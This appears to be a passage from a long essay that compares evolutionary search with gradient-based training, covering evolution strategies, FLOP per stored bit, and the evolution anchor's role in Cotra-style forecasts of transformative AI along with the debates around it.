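Evolution strategies turn the random-direction method into a practical way to train networks. The program makes copies of a model, adds small random changes to each copy's parameters and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original model's parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated bodies. On most of the games, it matched a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. It used 3 to 10 times as much data but roughly a third as much computation on each piece of data, partly because it skipped backpropagation. The networks had at most a few million parameters, and most researchers assumed the method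 would fail on much larger ones.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested that assumption on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, already trained on large amounts of text. The task was to combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With a population of only 30, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with 18 to 21 for two standard reinforcement-learning methods given the same number of practice questions. It usually needed less than a fifth of the questions to match them. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for every model but used the same settings for all the evolution runs.

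Sarkar and colleagues made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. A layer of a network is a grid of numbers, and changing a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 at random normally takes almost 17 million random numbers for each member of the population. EGGROLL instead multiplies a random column by a random row, which takes only 8,192 random numbers. This made training with large populations over 100 times faster for models with billions of parameters. With 32 graphics processors running for 12 hours, it raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model on a 2025 mathematics competition from 7 to 33 per cent. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) describes a version that needs only one test per random direction, because it compares each variant with the rest of the population.

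| Training | Parameters | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues, games | Up to a few million | 1,440 or 10,000 (later accounts differ) | Matched reinforcement learning with 3 to 10 times the data |
| Qiu and colleagues, arithmetic | 0.5 to 8 billion | 30 | Beat reinforcement learning with the same number of questions |
| Sarkar and colleagues, arithmetic | 1.5 billion | Up to 1,024 | 35 per cent accuracy, against 23 for reinforcement learning with the same hardware and time |
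| Sarkar and colleagues, text from scratch | Roughly a few million | Up to 1,048,576 | Slightly beat backpropagation with about 180 times the processor time |

The first three rows compare two kinds of trial and error: selection, which varies the model's parameters, and reinforcement learning, which varies the words in its answers. Reinforcement learning has no true gradient to follow here, because the program that checks an answer gives one score at the end, and that score has no derivative with respect to the parameters. It has to try many answers and estimate from their scores which words to make more likely.

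Later studies have had more mixed results. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that evolution strategies and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy but changed the model's parameters in different ways. Immanuel Abdi and colleagues reported in 2026 that evolution strategies make language models forget earlier abilities. Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained a model to give shorter answers. Evolution strategies changed its behaviour less than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning sometimes led it to produce short strings of nonsense.

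### Why thirty variants can be enough

The penalty formula implies that a population of 30 should achieve almost nothing with a billion parameters. The useful part of each update would be nearly 6,000 times shorter than the noise. But the formula assumes the worst case, in which the slope changes equally fast in every direction. If most directions are flat, noise along them does no harm. The factor then becomes approximately

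1 + (m + 1)/N

where m is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. If 100 directions are equally curved and all the others are flat, m is 100. A population of 30 then makes more than a fifth of the progress of an exact gradient step, however many parameters the model has.

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) gives this kind of explanation for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from text. It shows that an update can achieve the largest possible improvement even if its noise is orders of magnitude larger than its signal, as long as curvature along the noise does little to reduce the improvement. *Neural Thickets* (2026) collects evidence that few directions matter in this setting, including a 2026 finding that a model can learn mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters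 hold just 416 bits, so the ability must have been almost complete beforehand.

Natural selection benefits from the same effect, because neutral mutations don't slow it down. Its penalty depends on the number of DNA letters that affect fitness, not the length of the genome. Breeding guppies for larger brains also resembled fine-tuning, since it adjusted an animal that already worked.

A network with random parameters has no such head start. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest population did much worse than the others. The largest reached 3.40 bits of uncertainty per character, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. Neither result is impressive, since Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that guessing each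 letter of English from only the one before it leaves 3.3 to 3.6 bits.

The roughly 180-fold difference in processor time probably understates the difference in computation. If each variant processed one piece of text per step, the population performed about 20,000 times as many operations as backpropagation on 16 pieces, though they were simpler operations on small whole numbers. The two networks also had different designs, and the one trained by backpropagation used a basic method that developers rarely choose for language models. A fair estimate of the gradient's advantage in this experiment is therefore a factor between a few hundred and tens of thousands, for a model with perhaps a few million parameters. Nobody has trained a large language model from scratch using a population of variants, so it isn't clear how fast the advantage grows with model size.

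### FLOP per stored bit

Another way to compare the two searches is to divide their computation by the information they stored. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured how much language models can memorise by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Since training takes six FLOP per parameter per word fragment, the number of parameters cancels out:

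FLOP per bit = 6 × fragments / 3.6

Developers of large open models have reported training on 15 to 36 trillion text fragments, which works out to 2.5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^13 FLOP per bit of capacity. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train 405 billion parameters, which can hold about 1.5 × 10^12 bits. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each fragment need less computation per bit.

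| Process | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|
| Evolution, counting all nervous systems | 10^32 to 10^33 |
| Evolution, counting only the human lineage | 10^23 to 10^27 |
| One human lifetime of learning | About 10^15 |
| Training a language model | 2.5 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^13 |
| Theoretical minimum for selection among worms | 2 × 10^11 |

Training appears to be 18 to 20 orders of magnitude more efficient than evolution as a whole, and 9 to 14 orders of magnitude more efficient than the human lineage. But using either figure as r would be a mistake. The minimum for worms is lower than the figure for language models, so selection isn't inherently this inefficient.

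Training and selection also acquire their bits in different ways. A model that memorises a string is given the right answer with every fragment and only has to store it. A hard drive stores information with far less computation still, but it doesn't search for anything. Selection has no right answer to copy, so a useful change must first arise by mutation and can then be selected only through its effect on survival.

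Memorised bits may also not improve a model's ability. Morris and colleagues found that models began to generalise once the data exceeded what they could memorise, so the measured capacity partly reflects what a model can do without understanding. A few bits in a genome can change a rule that wires billions of synapses, whereas a model may use as many bits to store a list of football results.

Learning within a lifetime is a closer match to gradient-based training than evolution is. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person remembers about 10^9 bits. A brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, or about 10^15 FLOP per bit remembered, which is within two orders of magnitude of the figure for language models. Most of the apparent advantage of gradient-based training over evolution therefore disappears when training is compared with another process that learns from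 examples.

### When there is no gradient to follow

Gradient-based training needs an objective that changes smoothly with every parameter, and preferably one that gives detailed feedback. Predicting text is ideal. Each fragment of text gives a well-trained model two or three bits of new information, so a document of 10,000 fragments provides 20,000 to 30,000 bits. A pass or fail mark on an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit, which is less than the roughly four bits that selection can get from counting an animal's offspring.

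Reinforcement learning is even harder when success is rare. If a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a developer who runs a million attempts will probably see only failures, and the estimated gradient will be zero. An evolving population gets stuck on the same kind of plateau, where no variant does better than the others. Developers train language models on text first so that the models succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

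Computer programs have no gradient, since changing one character usually stops them from running. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches for better programs with an evolutionary method, but a language model writes the mutations, using earlier programs and their scores. Another program tests each result, and the best versions become parents of the next. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions from a weaker model.

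Whether informed mutations save computation depends on how expensive the tests are. As a made-up example, suppose that one random edit in a billion improves a program, compared with one in 100 of a model's edits, and that the model uses 10^15 FLOP to write each edit:

| FLOP per test | Random edits, FLOP per improvement | Model's edits, FLOP per improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
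| 10^12 | 10^21 | 10^17 |

Random edits are more efficient when tests take almost no computation, but the model's edits are 10,000 times more efficient when each test takes 10^12 FLOP. Testing a new brain design takes a lot of computation because the brain has to learn for a long time, so informed edits like the model's should help most in a search for general intelligence.

Later systems apply the method to AI itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) edits its own code and keeps a growing collection of versions. In 80 rounds it raised its score on a standard test of software repair from 20 to 50 per cent. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a successor from the same year, AIDE², that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. Lo and Zhao also see a resemblance to evolution in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of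 fluids. About 10,000 AI agents shared intermediate results and built on the promising ones. OpenAI reported that the agents took about 88 hours to reach a proposed solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it with the proof checker Lean. In the proposed solution, a smoothly forced flow develops a singularity, a point where the equations break down.

Lo and Zhao also compare mathematical models of three kinds of evolution. In their Darwinian model, behaviour is inherited unchanged, and adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare at first. In the Lamarckian model, individuals pass on what they learn, so the population doesn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. In the agent-directed model, individuals also test several variants of themselves and keep the best. If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest.

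Testing more variants always increases the rate of adaptation in this model, but with diminishing returns. On the easiest problems, the gain grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 1,000 only triples it. On harder problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. If the test rewards the wrong behaviour, the population reaches that behaviour sooner with more variants.

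### What human text already contains

A language model can propose good edits because it has read what programmers wrote, and most of its other abilities also come from text written by people. Those people had brains that evolution produced, and they used languages, mathematics and techniques that took thousands of years to develop. A model that learns to continue a proof, for example, doesn't have to discover what a proof is. The computation used in training therefore measures how hard it is to learn from the results of a search, and leaves out the difficulty of the search itself.

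Even by a narrow count, people contributed a large amount of computation to the training text. Writing 15 trillion word fragments at about one per second would have taken them 15 trillion seconds, during which their brains would have performed 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 400 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1. The true figure is lower because some pages are copies or machine-written, but the count excludes the thinking, education and experiments behind the text, and the evolution of the writers.

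This objection matters less for a developer's budget, because the text already exists and developers can use it without repeating the search that produced it. Starting from human knowledge is a legitimate way to build general AI with less computation than evolution used. The objection matters more for abilities that people have never written down, or that nobody has yet.

Some systems have become highly skilled without human examples. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and games against itself, and surpassed every human player. But Go has a clear winner, and a computer can simulate a game perfectly using very little computation. A developer who wanted general intelligence without human text would need a far richer world to train the model in, and a measure of success that rewarded small improvements long before the model was intelligent.

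## What the evidence does to the compute bound and to forecasts

Human text is one of several reasons why general AI might need far less computation than evolution used, but other corrections would raise the 10^41 FLOP estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms of the evolution anchor and found estimates in FLOP only for those that would raise it. Correcting for the inefficiency of evolutionary search would lower the anchor, but for that correction they found only a suggestion to give the anchor less weight. The table gives rough sizes for both kinds of correction, in orders of magnitude.

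| Correction | Effect on the anchor | Plausible size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the environment | Raises it | 0 to 7 | Weak. Existing games suggest a doubling, but none has a world for evolving animals |
| Luck | Raises it | 0 to 6, possibly far more | Fairly good that getting from worms to crows took little luck, weak for the last step |
| Organisms outside our lineage | Lowers it | 0 to 9 | Good that they make up most of the count, weak on whether a developer could leave them out |
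| Selection not aimed at intelligence | Lowers it | 2 to 5, with guesses up to 25 | Good on direction, weak on size |
| Blind variation | Lowers it | 2 to 8 | Strong on direction, but the only measurements come from small models |
| Inherited human data | Lowers it | 0 to 11 | Strong that it helps, very weak on size |

Two experiments suggest how much computation a developer could save by selecting for intelligence directly. Van Hofwegen's bacteria evolved citrate use in less than 1/300 as many generations as Lenski's, and selection changed the brain size of guppies almost 5,000 times faster than evolution enlarged human brains. Both comparisons are in generations, not FLOP, and may not carry over to general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom guessed that the savings could be as large as 25 orders of magnitude.

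The low end of the range for blind variation comes from a small language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch, where using a gradient was between a few hundred and tens of thousands of times more efficient than selection. The high end is the worst-case penalty for a random search over the 2 × 10^8 letters of human DNA under selection.

The figure for human data compares how much feedback each process gets for its computation. Selection gets at most about four bits from a human lifetime of 10^24 FLOP, or one bit per 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per text fragment, and each fragment provides two or three bits, so a bit takes about 10^12 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude less. But a bit about the next word of a web page may be worth much less than a bit about how to build a brain, and the gap disappears if we compare training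 with selection among worms.

### Corrections that overlap

Adding up the rows of the table would count some savings twice. The most important overlap is between luck and the organisms outside our lineage. Suppose a million lineages had the same small chance of producing human-level intelligence, and one did. A developer who simulates a single lineage uses a millionth of the computation but has about a one in a million chance of success. The two corrections therefore cancel unless the developer can tell early which lineages are promising.

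How much luck a search needs also depends on what the developer rewards. Citrate use evolved rarely in Lenski's flasks but routinely in Van Hofwegen's, where selection favored it more strongly, so a search aimed at intelligence might need less luck than evolution did.

The advantages of gradients and of directed selection are hard to separate, because a gradient needs an error measure, and choosing that measure already directs the search. Sarkar and colleagues gave both methods the same objective, so their result measures the gradient's advantage alone. Evolution and language models differ by 18 to 20 orders of magnitude in FLOP per bit, but this gap already includes the effects of gradients, human data and the choice of animals, so it can't be combined with separate estimates of those effects without counting them twice.

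Finally, a developer who trains on text doesn't have to simulate an environment. That saving doesn't apply to a developer who simulates a world from scratch.

### Two worked cases

Both cases below describe a developer who starts without human data. Every number was chosen from the ranges above, so the totals show what the assumptions imply and are not forecasts.

| | Case for a loose bound | Case against |
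|---|---|---|
| Starting total | 10^41 FLOP | 10^41 FLOP |
| Organisms outside our lineage | −6 | 0 |
| Cost of the environment | +0.3 | +3 |
| Luck | +2 | +6 |
| Selection aimed at intelligence | −3 | −2 |
| Gradients instead of blind variation | −4 | −4 |
| **Computation needed** | **2 × 10^30 FLOP** | **10^44 FLOP** |

In the first case, the developer can recognise promising lineages, one rerun in a hundred succeeds, and simulating the world takes as much computation as simulating the brains. Evolution's total is then almost 11 orders of magnitude higher than the computation needed. In the second, the developer has to simulate every lineage, one rerun in a million succeeds, and the world takes a thousand times as much computation as the brains. Evolution's total is too low by a factor of a thousand in this case, so it isn't an upper bound.

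The cases differ by nearly 14 orders of magnitude, and 10 of those come from how they treat lineages and luck. Both factors depend on how many of Earth's lineages could have reached human-level intelligence. Evidence from crows and octopuses can't settle that question, because neither reached that level. If the luck correction in the second case were two orders of magnitude instead of six, the total would be 10^40 FLOP, and the anchor would be a tight bound.

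Whether evolution was lucky matters much less if human text is a good enough starting point for general AI. The text comes from the one lineage that succeeded, so a developer training on it would not need to simulate a world or rerun evolution a million times. Removing both from the second case cuts its compute by nine orders of magnitude, to 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor.

The starting total is itself uncertain by almost six orders of magnitude, but a change there would move both results equally.

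### How forecasters used the anchor

The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP applied to the methods of 2020. Cotra expected later methods to halve the requirement every two years until it had fallen by five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP, after about 33 years. This was the largest improvement she assumed for any anchor, compared with only two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor.

Cotra then estimated when anyone could afford that much computation. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that no project would cost more than 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. A dollar bought very roughly 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so it would eventually buy 10^23. If the US economy grew tenfold by 2100, 1 per cent of it would be about two trillion dollars, which would buy 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

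That is slightly less than 10^36, but the anchor's uncertainty range was wide. In a discussion below *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky said that the evolution anchor by itself implied about a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI this century. Cotra's model gave the anchor a weight of 10 per cent, so it contributed about 5 of the 78 percentage points that the model assigned to transformative AI by 2100. It contributed very little of the probability before 2050.

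Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) cut the weight to 3 per cent, or 5 per cent in a version that allowed for considerations outside the model. Hobbhahn argued that gradient-based training is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that human knowledge lets AI systems skip large parts of evolution. Both reasons are sound, but the lower weight made little difference to the forecast. Moving seven percentage points to anchors that would almost certainly be affordable by 2100 adds at most 3.5 points to the chance of transformative AI by then. Hobbhahn's median was 2036 instead of 2052 mainly for other reasons, such as faster algorithmic progress and a lower estimate of the computation a model needs to match a brain.

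Jennifer Lin objected that the anchor ignores the range of designs that evolution searched. Ahuja and Schmidt explain that Lin wanted to estimate the size of the space of possible brains and then the computation needed to search it, perhaps with a brute-force search as an upper limit. Lin thought this space was much larger than the space of 2020 AI designs, and that nobody knew how to specify it. Brains send signals backwards as well as forwards, have complicated rules for how their activity changes over time, and rewire themselves throughout life.

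The size of a search space doesn't reliably predict how long the search will take, though. A brute-force search couldn't find even a typical bacterial gene, but evolution improves such genes easily because working sequences lie close together. A stronger version of Lin's objection is that perhaps none of the designs available in 2020 could have become generally intelligent. If so, no amount of computation would have been enough without new ideas. Lin thought the necessary breakthroughs could take far longer than 30 years.

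### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined conversations with forecasters. In one, set in about 2006, a forecaster has estimated that all brains before modern humans performed about 10^43 operations in total, and believes this estimate fixes Moravec's mistake of leaving out the search for the right program.

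Yudkowsky replies that evolution and AI researchers use computation so differently that one total can't be used to estimate the other. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can tell that this comparison is useless because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing computation would look just as useless if we knew how evolution and AI researchers each produce intelligence.

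The computation that AI needs also falls as its designers learn more. To predict when general AI will arrive, a forecaster would need to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computation AI would need at each level of knowledge, and can't learn either from biology.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of this criticism treats the anchors as predictions of how people will build AI, when their main use is to set limits. If one expensive method becomes affordable by a certain date, developers will probably have found that method or a cheaper one by then. Karnofsky accepted that 10^43 might be a bad median estimate, but considered it still relevant because people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

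Karnofsky also explained when comparing power consumption would be worthwhile. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and start to succeed at tasks such as vision as its consumption approached the brain's. He thought computation came much closer to meeting such conditions than power did.

One commenter replied that Karnofsky had assumed the point in dispute, that human research follows the same path as evolution or a faster one. The commenter agreed that the compute needed to simulate evolution in enough detail would be an upper bound, but thought the bound was too large, and the necessary level of detail too uncertain, to help anyone predict a date.

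Yudkowsky's argument works well against using 10^41 as a best guess, as Cotra did when she gave it a 10 per cent weight. It is much weaker against using 10^41 as an upper bound, because the bound can hold even if the two processes are dissimilar, as long as human methods are good enough to outweigh whatever the count left out. Yudkowsky is more confident than Karnofsky that AI can be far more efficient than biology, so they disagree more about whether such a loose bound is useful than about whether it holds.

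### How far current training is from the anchor

In 2022, Epoch AI compared the anchor with Google's language model PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost 17 orders of magnitude less. Epoch AI later estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Leading developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, so the size of the largest runs in late 2026 is less certain. If training computation kept growing at its recent rate of 3.6 times a year, the largest run would have used about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. The true figure could be lower, since new models don't always use more computation than earlier ones. GPT-5, for example, probably used less than GPT-4.5.

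An estimate of 3 × 10^27 FLOP is 13.5 orders of magnitude below the anchor. Including experiments and failed runs might multiply the total by ten. Adding the computation done by the brains of the researchers who designed the methods could bring it to 10^29 FLOP, still 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

Systems trained with this much computation can do a lot of skilled work. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. That length was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

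But a model with a 50% success rate still fails often, and many human projects take weeks or months and have no answer that a program can check. The forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI would have to handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development.

If these systems are close to general intelligence, actual training runs are much better evidence about the bound than any calculation from biology. Once a general AI has been trained, we will know that the computation used was enough, whatever the right adjustments for luck or the environment. Even if it takes a thousand times more computation than the largest runs of 2026, the anchor will have been too high by more than ten orders of magnitude.

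Someone who thinks current systems lack something essential would answer that the computation used to train them doesn't show how much general AI would need. The largest runs have already used about 3,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years. A person might hear and read a billion words in that time, while developers train large models on at least 15,000 times as many. Yet people go on learning throughout their lives, often from a single example, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. On this view, the hard part of evolution's search was finding a brain that learns so much from so little data, and developers have used human text to get around that problem without solving it.

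This is a reasonable objection to treating the gap as proof that the bound is loose. It doesn't show that the bound is tight, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to find the missing part. Researchers might write it down after a few months of experiments, or finding it might take 10^40 FLOP.

The objection also becomes harder to defend as models handle longer and more varied tasks. In 2021, Yudkowsky expected a human-sized version of GPT's design, trained with the methods of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly similar to GPT could become transformative. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky, although developers also added reinforcement learning and let models do more computation before they answer.

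### What went wrong with the 2020 forecast

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which now looks decades too late to most forecasters. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the reasons. It gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but this seems to be a slip, because it describes the figure as Cotra's count of the computation in all animal brains, which was 10^41 FLOP.

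Alexander concludes that Cotra's main error was her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI suggest that they became three times as efficient each year. Together with growth in computation, this made training 10.7 times as effective each year, instead of the 3.6 times that Cotra's assumptions implied. Over five years, that is a factor of 140,000 instead of 600.

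The error came largely from relying on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured the fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, it had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on a transformative task would be slower than on such a narrow one, and assumed a halving time of two to three and a half years. Alexander argues that the adjustment should have gone the other way, because matching AlexNet was an easy goal with few improvements left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had many. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

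Even if the estimate of evolution's computation stays the same, an error in the growth rate of effective computation can move the forecast date by more than a decade. GPT-3's training used about 17.5 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. Starting from 2020, effective computation would close that gap in about 31 years if it grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and in about 17 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7. This rough calculation only illustrates the effect of the growth rate, because neither rate could continue for that long. Spending would outgrow the economy, and methods can't improve forever.

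The anchors contributed little to the mistake. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the human-brain estimate with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the predicted date for general AI moved to 2030.

One published reply to Alexander was more critical, arguing that averaging several estimates helps only if the method behind them is sound, and that an anchor consisting almost entirely of computation by worms should have made readers doubt the others too. The reply also disputed Alexander's view that AI had advanced without a change of paradigm. It argued that letting models do more computation before they answer had changed how their abilities grow, as Yudkowsky had warned new methods would.

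The first point is a good reason not to average the evolution anchor with the others, since a high estimate and a low one can cancel out even if neither is meaningful. The anchor may still be useful as a limit despite the worms, because an upper bound can include computation that turned out to be unnecessary. On the second point, the new technique greatly improved models' abilities, but its gains are small compared with the many orders of magnitude between the anchors.

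David Schneider-Joseph noticed a different problem, which Alexander reported in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra estimated that 2020 algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

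The evolution anchor has the same weakness. "About as efficient as natural selection" could describe the methods of 2000 or 2040 as easily as those of 2020, but Cotra counts improvements from 2020. If the compute requirement halves every two years, moving that starting date by twenty years changes the requirement for any given year by a factor of about 1,000.

### The anchor in current forecasts

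Most current forecasts hardly use the evolution anchor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes models that extrapolate trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. The central estimates from these models and from prediction markets are now in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in the previous survey.

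Some of these models still compare the computation AI needs with what developers can afford, as Cotra did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* forecast, has praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of what general AI requires. Forecasts based on METR's measurements don't need such an estimate, because they extend the trend in what AI systems can do. Ahuja and Schmidt noted in 2023 that biological anchors were becoming less useful, since forecasters could extrapolate from the growing abilities of real systems.

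The anchor still matters to people who doubt that those trends will continue. If progress stalled far below general intelligence, forecasters would again have to ask how much computation a search for the missing part could take, and evolution would be the only search known to have succeeded. They would then need a better estimate of how lucky evolution was than anyone has now, since raising the compute estimate by six orders of magnitude to correct for luck could make such a search infeasible this century.
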